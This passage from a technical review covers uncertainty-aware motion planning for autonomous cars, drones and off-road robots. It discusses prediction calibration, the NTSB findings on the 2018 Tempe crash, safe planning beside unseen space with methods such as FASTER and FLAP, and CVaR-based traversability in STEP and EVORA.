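Inflating the covariances lowered both predictors' scores. Shrinking them hardly helped Trajectron++, so width alone does not explain its low score. Its score falls about as steadily as HAICU's, although Shah and colleagues describe its response as erratic. HAICU scored best with a factor of 1/3, which they take as evidence that its predictions are too cautious, but the gain from 0.73 to 0.77 is smaller than its standard error. Unscaled HAICU scored 0.73 here and 0.79 in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference, so shifts of a few hundredths mean little.

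Some of the excess caution may come from the planner itself. For a 1% limit, it would draw an ellipse that contains 99% of the other car's predicted positions and avoid touching the car at any position inside it. In two dimensions, this ellipse extends 3.03 standard deviations. With the worked example's standard deviation of 0.3 m, that is 0.91 m instead of 0.70 m. The resulting risk is at most 0.12%, about an eighth of the limit. Shah and colleagues wrongly call this the smallest region that satisfies the limit. Multiplying the covariances by about 0.6 would give a smaller region that also satisfies it, even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated.

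The test still helps show how accurate a stated standard deviation has to be. Halving every standard deviation (multiplying the variance by 1/4) had no clear effect on the score, although a planner that uses 0.3 m when the true value is 0.6 m takes a 12% risk at each tight pass. The two results are compatible if tight passes are rare in the test scenes.

### Perfect predictions and poor plans

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, argue that such scenes are rare. They describe a standard set of nuPlan scenarios as mostly simple situations that a car can handle by following its lane. That would also explain why constant velocity did so well.

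One paper tested three planners that combine prediction with planning, running each with its own predictions, with no predictions, and with the true future movements of other road users. Using the true movements did not improve driving. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian at a junction when it had perfect predictions but avoided the same pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate ones. It may have learned to weigh risks using its own noisy predictions and so kept too little distance when given exact ones, but the paper does not test this.

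Distelzweig and colleagues blame the planners' candidate paths. In a scene where the car had to change lanes several times to reach its goal, four learned planners proposed 15 paths each, and none of the 60 changed lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues instead generated candidates by rule, with five target speeds for each lane along the route, and used predictions mainly to check for collisions. Their method did much better than existing ones in unusual and highly interactive scenes.

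This result limits what propagating uncertainty can achieve. The best action may well depend on the spread of predicted outcomes, but a planner benefits only if that action is among its candidates. The experiment removed prediction errors instead of describing them, so it does not show that uncertainty estimates are useless. But a planner that cannot make use of the true future is unlikely to make good use of a probability distribution over possible futures.

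### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's records that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the vehicle was travelling at 44 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

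| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the test vehicle's path |
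| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary, and normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that the object would stay still or move parallel to the test vehicle, while the woman was walking steadily towards the vehicle's path.

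The system could have detected her sideways movement from her earlier positions, without classifying her. If each position had a standard deviation of 0.2 m, two positions measured one second apart would give her sideways speed with a standard deviation of about 0.28 m/s, a fifth of a walking pace of 1.4 m/s. Within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the vehicle needed about 42 m to stop, so it could have stopped in time if it had started braking a little over two seconds before the impact.

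Li and colleagues rightly cite the crash as an example of planning software relying on doubtful perception results, but class probabilities alone might not have prevented it. A belief such as 45% vehicle, 45% other and 10% bicycle would have been a reason to doubt that she was following the lane. It still would not have included a person crossing the road, because the system did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The more basic problem was that the system lost the track of her positions, which did not depend on her class.

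The system also had a crude way of handling uncertainty about whether an emergency was real. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The vehicle covered about 19 m in that second. The system calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so it then planned only a gradual slowdown, and the vehicle struck the woman at 39 mph.

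Other safeguards failed besides prediction. According to the NTSB, the safety operator was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity had she been attentive. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

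Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second suppression. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the company ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. The software classified the woman correctly at about 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also contained other changes, so this result cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

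### Uncertainty that would change the plan

Much of a vehicle's uncertainty makes no difference to what it should do, such as whether an object behind a crash barrier is a bin or a post box. Chen and colleagues propose to address only the uncertainty that would change the plan. Their car can send images to a large vision-language model on a remote server. The model recognises more kinds of object than the car's own detector but takes time to reply, so the car should query it only when the answer is likely to be useful.

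To estimate this, the software samples possible arrangements of the scene from the stated uncertainty and runs the planner on each. It then compares the cost of each plan with the cost of the current, cautious one:

expected gain = average of (current cost − cost in the sampled scene) / current cost

Suppose the cautious plan steers around a doubtful object and has a penalty of 10. If 20% of the sampled scenes allow a direct path with a penalty of 5, half as much, and the rest leave the plan unchanged, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The car sends a query if this gain exceeds a penalty for computation and delay, and if the reply should arrive before the car reaches the object.

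On a simulated 110 m route with four unknown objects, the car made two queries with the new method and finished in 22.4 seconds. With a query every 5 seconds, it made four and took 24.1 seconds. Changing the interval to 5.5 seconds reduced the time to 23.5 seconds, so about a third of the new method's advantage depended on the timing of the fixed queries. In tests with one unknown object or none, fixed intervals were slightly faster. With two unknown objects, the new method was 2.2 seconds faster and had a success rate more than 6% higher. In a scene with a slow vehicle ahead, it took 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4, because a query made while following that vehicle led the car to overtake it.

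These results come only from simulation, but the principle is sound and applies to any action that gathers information. The calculation does not quite measure the value of the remote model's answer, because the sampled scenes differ only in the positions of objects and the remote model mostly helps to identify them.

More seriously, the gain calculation can only consider possibilities that the stated uncertainty includes. In Tempe, most of the system's interpretations before the last 1.5 seconds led to the same plan, to drive on. A calculation based on those interpretations would have found no gain from resolving the uncertainty, because none of them was a person crossing the road. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the first screening step flagged only 61% of objects of unknown types, and the rest would not have reached the gain calculation.

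### Networks that pass features instead of distributions

End-to-end networks map sensor data straight to motion, so engineers don't have to choose which distributions to pass between stages. As *SUPER-AD* (2025) explains, engineers train perception, prediction and planning together. The network passes internal features between these stages, which are long lists of numbers without a fixed meaning. These features can preserve ambiguities that no engineer thought to describe, such as a posture that suggests someone is about to step off the kerb. Training also adjusts the features to improve the final plan, which is a rough way of selecting the uncertainty that matters.

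Learned features are hard to check. Engineers can compare a stated standard deviation of 0.3 m with the actual errors and find that it should be 0.6 m. They cannot do this with a learned feature, or use one to calculate a safety margin or a chance constraint. The usual training also does not guarantee that a network will keep information about rare dangers, since dropping it barely changes the average error on ordinary drives.

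*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping an explicit planning step. In tests on recorded drives, a network that imitated human drivers stayed within 0.30 m of the human's path after 3 seconds, but its plans led to a collision in 30.6% of cases. Training it to predict other road users' movements as well reduced this only to 30.2%. A planner that explicitly optimises its path against predicted movements collided in 3.7% of cases, and the paper's own planner, which uses samples of possible futures, collided in 1.0%. However, the imitation networks were weak baselines, with accelerations more than ten times those of the human drivers. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using several samples from the benefit of the rest of the new planner.

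Some recent networks combine the two approaches. *SUPER-AD* adds an estimate of perception uncertainty to an end-to-end planner. Its claim that earlier planners of this kind overlooked such uncertainty is too broad, since Yang and colleagues passed on the uncertainty of the perceived map in the same year. *DriveMind* (2026) carries several weighted interpretations of the scene from one moment to the next instead of starting over with one, a kind of memory that the system in Tempe lacked.

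*DriveMind* summarises its uncertainty as the entropy of the weights wₖ, −Σ wₖ ln wₖ. Three interpretations with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, and three equal ones have 1.10. Entropy is easy to monitor, but it does not reflect the consequences of each interpretation. An even split between "van" and "lorry" has the same entropy as an even split between "will wait" and "will pull out", but only the second is normally a reason to brake.

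## Moving safely beside space the sensors have not seen

A chance constraint needs an error distribution. A detector can supply one for the position of a parked van, but not for what is behind the van. That space may contain a wall, a child or nothing, and no measurement indicates which is more likely. A wider margin around the van allows only for errors in the van's position, and more readings from the same spot give no information about the space behind it. The planner therefore has to assume something about the hidden space and limit how fast the vehicle approaches the edge of it.

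### The speed that a clear view allows

Suppose a car has a clear view of length d, brakes at a and takes a time t to respond. It can stop before the edge of its view if its speed v satisfies

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

so the highest safe speed is

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

With 20 m of clear view, braking at 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, this is 11.9 m/s, or about 43 km/h. The car covers 2.4 m before the brakes act and 17.6 m while they do. Changing one figure at a time gives:

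| Change | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 m/s |
| 40 m of clear view | 17.1 m/s |
| 5 m of clear view | 5.6 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 10.8 m/s |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 8.6 m/s |

Speed grows roughly with the square root of the view, so twice the view allows only 44% more speed.

### Inevitable collision states

At 15 m/s, the same car needs 31 m to stop. If a wall spans the road 20 m ahead, the car is already in an inevitable collision state, which means that no available control action can avoid a collision. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Fraichard and Asama. A planner that only checks the next 10 m of its path for obstacles would not detect the wall.

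Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, extend the idea to space the sensors have not observed. They define a safe policy as a rule that takes everything the robot has perceived so far and returns an action certain to stay in free space, in every environment that agrees with those perceptions. Their argument then takes four steps:

1. A safe policy must avoid collisions in every environment that the robot's observations allow.
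2. One of those environments has obstacles in all the space the robot has not observed.
3. If the robot can no longer avoid leaving the space it has observed to be free, it will crash in that environment.
4. A safe policy must therefore never let the robot get into such a state.

The argument depends on the word "every". Anyone who wants a guarantee without assumptions about the building must accept the first step, because a corridor may end even when there is strong evidence that it continues. An engineer who would accept a robot that is safe in 99.9% of buildings can reject that step.

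The robot may still guess what lies ahead, as long as it uses the guess only to choose among safe actions. Janson and colleagues prove that with a correct guess, the robot does as well as any safe policy can. With a wrong guess, it may take a longer route but still does not crash. Among other options, they suggest basing the guess on an outdated map, updated with the space the sensors have since found to be free or blocked.

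### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes stationary obstacles, perfect sensing, and exact knowledge of how the robot moves and what state it is in. The worked example shows how much the result depends on some of these assumptions.

Suppose a wet road limits a car's braking to 2 m/s², but its planner still assumes 4 m/s². If the car is travelling at 11.9 m/s, it will still be moving at 8.4 m/s when it reaches the edge of its 20 m view. Planning with the lower figure restores the guarantee that the car can stop within its view, but requires it to drive more slowly. Steering errors need a similar allowance, which engineers can take from a tracking error bound, a limit on how far the vehicle strays from its planned path.

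Sensing errors can be as harmful. If a cable hangs across the road and the lidar detects it only from 10 m, the car hits it at 8.9 m/s because it treated the blocked space as clear. An occupancy grid marks space as free when the estimated probability that it is occupied falls below a threshold, so the safety guarantee is only as reliable as that threshold and the sensor model. An error in the car's global position matters less, as long as the car and the edge of its view are on the same recent local map.

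If obstacles can move, a car can stop correctly and still be in the path of a lorry. Space the car has observed to be free may also be occupied by the time it arrives.

### Free, blocked or like places seen before

*FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple ways to treat unseen space. Optimistic planners treat it as free, which makes planning fast and encourages exploration. Pessimistic planners treat it as occupied, which is safer but can leave a drone trapped in a dead end. A third approach uses similar places to estimate how likely the space is to be free.

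Assuming that unseen space is free is dangerous mainly at high speed. Janson and colleagues describe a robot whose stopping distance from top speed is longer than its sensor range. If it heads for the goal at full speed until it senses something, it is certain to hit any obstacle in its path far enough from the start. A slower robot that can always stop within the space it sees does not depend on that assumption.

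Treating unseen space as blocked can lengthen a robot's route. In *FASTER*, Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020) list results for several drone planners in ten simulated forests. The drone flew an average of 105 m to reach the goal with a planner that treated unseen space as free, and 156 m with one that treated it as blocked. Both of these planners reached the goal in nine of the ten forests.

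Many planners treat unseen space as free when choosing a route and as blocked when checking whether the vehicle can stop. *FLAP* does this with two distance fields, one giving the distance to the nearest obstacle and the other the distance to the nearest obstacle or unseen cell.

### Learned collision probabilities

People walk briskly round corners in office buildings because they know from experience that corridors rarely end in a wall just out of sight. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, gave a small radio-controlled car similar experience. In principle, the car could calculate its risk of collision from a probability distribution over all possible maps, but nobody has a realistic one. If every arrangement of free and occupied map cells is equally likely, the walls of a corridor are no evidence that the corridor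 continues.

One group of researchers used simulation to learn the probability of a collision directly. They put a simulated car at a random place in a training map, simulated a lidar scan and picked a random action. A second planner, which had the true map, searched for any way to continue for another 6 m without a crash. If it found none, the example counted as a collision. The car later compares its situation with about 50,000 such examples using four features: the distance to the nearest known obstacle along the action, the average range of view ahead, the length of straight free space, and the speed at the end of the action.

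The estimated probability of collision is

P = (α + Σ kᵢyᵢ) / (α + β + Σ kᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if example i counted as a collision and 0 if not, and kᵢ is larger the more that example resembles the present situation. The constants α and β add five imaginary examples, α of them collisions. If the car can stop within known-free space, α is zero.

Suppose an action would leave the car unable to stop within known-free space, and four of the five imaginary examples for that action are collisions. In a familiar corridor with the equivalent of 100 similar examples, two of them collisions, the estimated collision probability is (2 + 4)/(100 + 5), or about 6%. In a forest with no similar examples, it is 4/5, or 80%. The car therefore takes corners quickly where it has relevant experience and falls back on the stopping-distance rule where it has none.

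The learned planner adds each action's travel time to its collision probability multiplied by a penalty, then picks the action with the lowest total. In 25 simulated hallway maps, with a suitable penalty, it drove the car about 80% faster than a cautious planner that always kept the ability to stop, and had no collisions. The learned planner broke the stopping-distance rule by 5.75 m on average, so the car often could not have stopped in time if the corridor had been blocked. In a real laboratory with sharp turns, the learned planner reached the goal in 11.5 s and the cautious planner in 23.7 s.

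A second simulation tested the imaginary examples. The car had trained only in hallways, but its route also led through forest. With the imaginary examples, it reached the goal in all 25 trials. Without them, it succeeded in 12% of trials, because in the forest it estimated the same 50% risk for every action and accelerated to full speed. The difference is convincing, although 25 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

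This protects the car in surroundings that look unfamiliar, but much less against a rare hazard in familiar ones. If someone has left a trolley just round an ordinary corner, the four features have the same values as in an empty corridor. The car has plenty of similar examples, so the imaginary ones have little effect.

Janson and colleagues compared this learned planner with their own in simulated hallways. Their planner had no collisions in 500 maps, which is guaranteed when its assumptions hold exactly. The learned planner could match its average travel time only with a collision probability of about 5%. They attribute their advantage to planning for future views. Their simulated car swung wide before a corner without being programmed to, which let it see into the next corridor sooner and brake less. Part of the learned planner's 80% gain over a cautious planner may therefore come from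 the cautious planner's failure to plan for future views, rather than from its requirement to be able to stop.

### A fast path with a safe fallback

*FASTER* speeds up a drone without giving up the ability to stop. In each planning cycle, it does the following:

1. It plans a fast trajectory towards the goal, through space that is either known to be free or unseen.
2. It finds where this trajectory enters unseen space, then looks for the last point before it from which the drone can still stop in time. The test compares v²/(2a) with the remaining distance along each horizontal axis.
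3. From that branch point, it plans a second trajectory that stays in known-free space and ends in a stop.
4. It commits the drone to the fast trajectory as far as the branch point, followed by the safe one.

Normally, a new plan is ready before the drone reaches the branch point, so the drone never flies the safe part. If the new plan is late, or the software finds none, the drone follows the committed trajectory to a stop. The safety proof starts with the first committed trajectory, which lies in free space. Each later one is either a new trajectory in free space or the previous one, which is still free because nothing has moved.

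*FASTER* lets a drone fly faster than planning only in known-free space does, although both methods can always stop. A planner confined to known space has to end each plan with a stop, which slows the drone from early on. *FASTER* puts the stop in the fallback, so it does not affect the part the drone expects to fly. In one test, a drone approaching a corner at 4.8 m/s reached 6.02 m/s on that part, compared with 5.06 m/s when it planned only in known-free space.

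Tordesillas and colleagues also tested what happens without the fallback, with an obstacle hidden just behind a corner:

| Maximum speed | Flights without a crash, with fallback | Without fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 m/s | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the stopping-distance formula. The drone must be flying slowly to have time to replan when the obstacle appears. Real drones using the method flew at up to 7.8 m/s among poles and cardboard boxes. However, external cameras measured their positions, so these flights did not test the fallback with the drifting position estimates that a drone would have in an unknown building.

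More recent drones fly much faster. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER*, credit *FASTER* with the idea of two trajectories and use it on a drone with a 28 cm wheelbase and a lidar. The drone flew at more than 20 m/s in real tests, and its planner had a failure rate 35.9 times lower than the methods they compared it with, according to HKU Engineering's *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025). The lidar's long range partly explains these results. HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours* gives the range as 70 m and the time between plans as 0.1 s. With 70 m of clear air and that delay, a drone at 20 m/s needs to brake at only about 3 m/s². The fallback trajectory matters more among trees and walls, where the view is much shorter.

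### Predicted maps that only guide the route

Machine learning can help without weakening the guarantee if its predictions affect only the part of the plan that the vehicle has not committed to. Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues (2019), in *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, trained a network on 75 simulated mazes to predict whether unseen cells are occupied. Their planner computes a trajectory all the way to the goal in two parts. The part in known space must avoid obstacles and end at zero speed. The part in unseen space incurs a penalty for each metre of

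0.25 / (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the space is occupied. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The penalty is 0.25 where the network predicts free space and 2.5 where it predicts a 90% chance of an obstacle. Because the penalty is finite, a wrong prediction cannot wall off the only route to the goal.

The simulated car never follows its planned path through unseen space exactly, but that path affects how it drives through known space. If the network predicts a left turn, for example, the car moves to the right beforehand and can take the turn faster. In 30 new mazes, it was only 7% to 8% slower than the fastest trajectory possible with a complete map. A simpler planner that headed for the edge of known space nearest the goal was much slower, especially at higher speeds.

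Replacing the network's predictions with the true map did not make the car any faster. Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that a better predictor could not improve their method, which is fair for these mazes but not for buildings with less regular layouts. The remaining 7% to 8% must come from other parts of the system, such as the stopping rule.

The guarantee slowed the car little here, partly because the car could stop well within its lidar's range. With the paper's friction figure, it needs about 0.9 m to stop from 4 m/s, and its lidar reached 7.5 m. When the researchers cut the lidar's range to 2.5 m, every planner they tested did badly. In the hallway tests by Janson and colleagues, the simulated car braked at 1 m/s² and would have needed about 40 m to stop from its top speed. How much a guarantee slows a vehicle depends largely on how the vehicle's stopping distance compares with how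 far its sensors can see.

### Narrow sensors and dead ends

A common objection to strict guarantees is that they can leave a vehicle stuck as well as slow. A vehicle that may move only through space it has observed cannot leave if its sensor cannot see the way out. Drones are prone to this because a drone tilts forward to accelerate, which points a lidar with a narrow vertical view at the ground rather than along its path. When a drone climbs, the space above it may be out of view.

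*FLAP* plans when a drone should look into unseen space before entering it. It splits each trajectory at the boundary between known and unseen space. In the known part, it reserves a stretch during which the drone turns and tilts so that its sensor covers the space ahead. It also chooses when this stretch begins, since looking too late leaves no room to brake. The drone must look ahead in this way only when it is flying too fast to stop before the boundary.

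Zhang and colleagues compared *FLAP* with *SUPER* and with their own version of *FASTER*, which limits the drone's tilt so that the path stays in view. They flew simulated drones through a winding corridor ten times with each method. The table gives the number of successful flights and their average duration.

| Vertical field of view | *FLAP* | *SUPER* | *FASTER* with a tilt limit |
|---|---|---|---|
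| 90° | 10 of 10, 40.8 s | 10 of 10, 41.9 s | 10 of 10, 44.4 s |
| 30° | 10 of 10, 51.8 s | None | 10 of 10, 55.1 s |
| 10° | 10 of 10, 69.9 s | None | 10 of 10, 85.7 s |
| 0.2° | 6 of 10, 155.6 s | None | None |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that *SUPER* failed at 30° and 10° because its intended path was mostly out of view at high speed, so it could not compute a fallback. This is more likely than the fallback path itself leaving the drone stuck, because the version of *FASTER* tested also keeps a fallback path and completed all those flights. It was slower because it could not tilt far enough to accelerate hard. In a maze with tall obstacles, though, the drone using *SUPER* did get stuck on its fallback path beside an obstacle and never explored the space below it, while the drone using *FLAP* looked there, found no way through and went round.

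*FLAP* gives up some certainty in return, because it treats its safety conditions as penalties that the software can trade against time and effort, whereas *FASTER* imposes them as hard limits.

### When known-free space fills up again

A fallback path through space that a drone has observed to be free can become unsafe if a moving obstacle suddenly enters it. *DYNUS* (Kondo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) therefore prepares several safe paths that branch off at different points along the fast trajectory. If an obstacle departs from its predicted motion and threatens the current plan, the drone takes the next safe path that is still clear. If none is clear, the planner generates an emergency path from the drone's current position, which takes microseconds to compute.

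In simulation, *DYNUS* had a 100% success rate and was about 25% faster than existing methods. But it lacks a safety proof like that of *FASTER*, because an emergency path might not exist. Kondo and colleagues also assume that the sensors can detect every obstacle and that no obstacle is trying to hit the drone.

A drone that learns to fly among stationary obstacles may not fly reliably among moving ones. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone trained only among stationary obstacles that averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 m in real flight. It also avoided a real obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s in all ten tests. In simulation, however, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 trials among dense moving obstacles.

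### Hidden pedestrians and side roads

On roads, the unseen space may contain someone who is about to leave it. Suppose a car passes a parked van with a sideways gap of c, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it at speed u. The pedestrian reaches the car's path after c/u seconds. Whenever this happens, the car can either stop in time or get past first if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in those seconds. This gives

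v ≤ 2a · (c/u − t)

With braking at 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the speed limits are:

| Gap between car and van | Pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s | Pedestrian runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.1 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 2 m | 9.8 m/s | 3.7 m/s |

Even these limits only ensure that the front of the car does not hit the pedestrian, who could still run into its side. With a gap of 1 m, someone sprinting at 5 m/s would reach the car's path before the brakes act, so no speed above zero satisfies the condition. A vehicle can be safe from any stationary obstacle in unseen space, but for moving ones engineers have to assume a limit on how fast a hidden person or vehicle can move, and the guarantee fails if someone exceeds it.

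*What's Hidden Matters* (2026) reports that assuming the worst about every blind spot is provably safe, but often makes the car overly cautious or "freezes" it in dense traffic. One remedy is to creep forward for a better view, which planners can work out by treating the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Moving sideways also helps. In the worked example, widening the gap from 1 m to 2 m more than doubles the car's speed limit when the possible hidden pedestrian is walking, even before counting the better view.

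A car can also use earlier observations to limit where hidden traffic could be. Suppose its sensors show that the last 30 m of a side road are empty just before a lorry blocks the view. If nobody on that road drives faster than 10 m/s, no hidden car can reach the junction for 3 seconds. If someone could be driving at 15 m/s, that time falls to 2 seconds. A planner without memory would treat the side road as occupied right up to the junction as soon as the view was blocked. A planner with memory keeps a set of all the positions and speeds that a hidden road user could have. At each update, it expands the set to include everywhere they could have moved, then removes the positions that the sensors now show to be empty.

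Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine this method, known as reachability analysis, with a planner that considers what the car will be able to observe later. The car can keep moving towards a blind junction if a later view will either show that the junction is empty or come early enough for the car to brake. This is similar to planning for several futures with a shared first action, but it doesn't require estimating the probability that a hidden car exists. Nyberg and colleagues report that the combined approach makes the car less cautious while still guaranteeing that it avoids collisions. They demonstrate this in only one simulated scenario, so it is unclear how much time the approach would save in ordinary traffic.

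Some driving networks make a more basic mistake and lose track of road users they have already detected. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a scene in which another vehicle completely hides a road user. SparseDrive, one of the driving networks to which *UncAD* added map uncertainty, then plans a path that crosses the hidden road user's actual future path. *BeyondSight* keeps an estimate of the hidden road user and plans a path with more clearance. This helps only with road users the car has detected before, so it doesn't help with someone who has stood behind a van since before the car arrived.

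Context could help the car anticipate people it has never detected. *What's Hidden Matters* criticises many existing methods for treating all blind spots alike, although a gap between parked cars outside a school is presumably riskier than one beside a blank wall. Estimating who is likely to emerge would let the car pass the wall faster. However, this approach would have the same weakness as learned collision probabilities, because a child can also run out beside a blank wall, and the car would then be going too fast to stop.

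## Terrain whose effect on the vehicle is uncertain

A vehicle with a clear view of the ground ahead may still be unable to predict how it will move across that ground. In one outdoor trial, a small four-wheeled robot had to reach a goal behind a mound of loose soil. It had started too close to the mound to go around it on flat ground, so its planner chose to drive up the gentler side. A human supervisor stopped the run because loose soil gives wheels little grip. More precise measurements of the mound's shape would not have helped. In *ProTrav*, Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026) call this an inherent limit of methods that use only geometry.

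Shape can also make harmless ground look dangerous. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) points out that a planner relying on shape may penalize tall grass as heavily as rocks. Off-road planners therefore try to estimate traversability, or how well a particular vehicle can cross a particular piece of ground.

### Traction and its worst cases

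One measure of traversability is traction, the achieved speed divided by the commanded speed. A robot that is commanded to drive at 1.5 m/s but moves at 0.9 m/s has a traction of 0.6. Wheel slip or a bush that holds the robot back can lower traction. Turning has its own traction, and when it is low, the robot swings wide of its planned curve. A planner can multiply its speed and turning commands by these two values to predict where the robot will go.

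Ground that looks the same can give very different traction. Suppose a robot's traction in a type of bush is 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. The mean is 0.76, a value that never occurs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction q of cases:

CVaR = (1/q) ∫₀^q Q(τ) dτ

where Q(τ) is the traction that a fraction τ of cases fall below. The worst 20% of cases all have a traction of 0.2, so their average is 0.2. The worst 40% consist of equal shares of 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55. With q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

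The choice of q can change the route. Suppose the commanded speed is 1.5 m/s, and the robot can take a 10 m shortcut through the bushes or a 15 m detour over firm ground with a traction of 0.95. The detour takes 10.5 seconds. At the mean traction, the shortcut would take 8.8 seconds, so a planner using the mean would choose it. But if the traction stays the same all the way through the bushes, the shortcut takes 7.4 seconds in four cases out of five and 33.3 seconds in the fifth, or 12.6 seconds on average. Using the mean traction underestimates this average because travel time is proportional to one divided by traction. With the worst-40% figure, the estimate is 12.1 seconds and the planner takes the detour.

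### STEP in the Subterranean Challenge

Planners used CVaR off-road before they used it for traction. In the first *STEP* paper, Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) applied it to the general risk of crossing each piece of ground, and tested their planner in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. In the longer *STEP* paper, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) describe an extended version that ran in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground.

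*STEP* needs no prior map. It builds a grid of ground heights from lidar and scores each cell for several hazards, including nearby obstacles, steps, slopes that could tip the robot over, drops and slippery surfaces. Each score has a mean and a standard deviation, and the software treats the scores as independent bell curves. Their weighted sum is then also a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the average over its worst fraction q is

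CVaR = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − q)) / q

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the worst 10%, the multiplier of σ is 1.75. A distant pile of scrap with a mean risk of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore gets 0.65, above the 0.5 that the risk maps mark as risky. If the robot approaches and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, the figure falls to 0.39 and the route opens up.

Drops are difficult to detect because they appear as gaps in the lidar data, as do parts of a new room that the beams have not yet reached. The software therefore treats a gap as a drop only after the robot has had an unblocked view of it from sufficiently different positions. If weak echoes surround the gap, the software classifies it as water.

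A robot that rejects every risky cell can trap itself. When *STEP* finds no acceptable route, it gradually raises the risk limit until it finds one. In 50 simulated runs, planning for nearly average conditions gave shorter paths, while planning for the worst 5% of conditions led to long detours through safer cells.

In the contest, the robots handled narrow corridors, a cluttered warehouse, a passage full of pipes and a small cave with loose rocks. The paper gives no success rate and no results for another planner on the same course, so these successes show that the method works in hard places but not how much CVaR contributed. One formula also needs correcting because, as printed, it caps the robot's speed at a multiple of the risk. That would allow higher speeds on riskier ground, where the formula is meant to lower them.

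Slippery ground was a weak point for Dixit and colleagues, who detected mud from the brightness of lidar echoes, a method they describe as a coarse classification. A bell curve also fits traction badly when the distribution has two peaks. For the bushes in the worked example, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts the average of the worst 20% of traction values at 0.37, almost twice the true value of 0.2.

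### EVORA: learning traction from a short drive

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) replaced the hand-made risk scores with traction learned from driving. A person drives the robot for 5 to 10 minutes while it records its traction and builds a map of heights and terrain types. Outdoors, an existing image network assigns each map cell one of 24 types, such as grass or mulch. For each cell the robot has crossed, the software makes a histogram of the traction readings, and a second network learns to predict these histograms from the heights and terrain types around the cell.

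The histogram can have two peaks, so it can describe the bushes correctly. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, because which bush will hold the robot back cannot be predicted from the recorded heights and terrain types.

The training procedure also accounts for the order of the bins. Suppose the true traction is in the ninth of ten bins. The usual loss for classifiers penalizes a prediction in the eighth bin as heavily as one in the first. Cai and colleagues add a loss based on how far probability has to move to turn the predicted histogram into the true one. This added loss is eight times as large for a prediction in the first bin as for one in the eighth.

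*EVORA* estimates epistemic uncertainty by using feature density to measure how familiar the ground is, as some learned detectors do for objects. It rescales this density to a confidence score, with 0 for the least familiar ground in the training data and 1 for the most familiar. A score below 0 means the ground is less familiar than any in the training data.

A Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible histograms, joins the two kinds of uncertainty. Its parameters act like counts of readings. It starts with one imaginary reading in every bin, and the network adds n more, distributed according to its prediction. The number n is proportional to the feature density. The resulting histogram is

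p = (n₀ · p₀ + n · p_net) / (n₀ + n)

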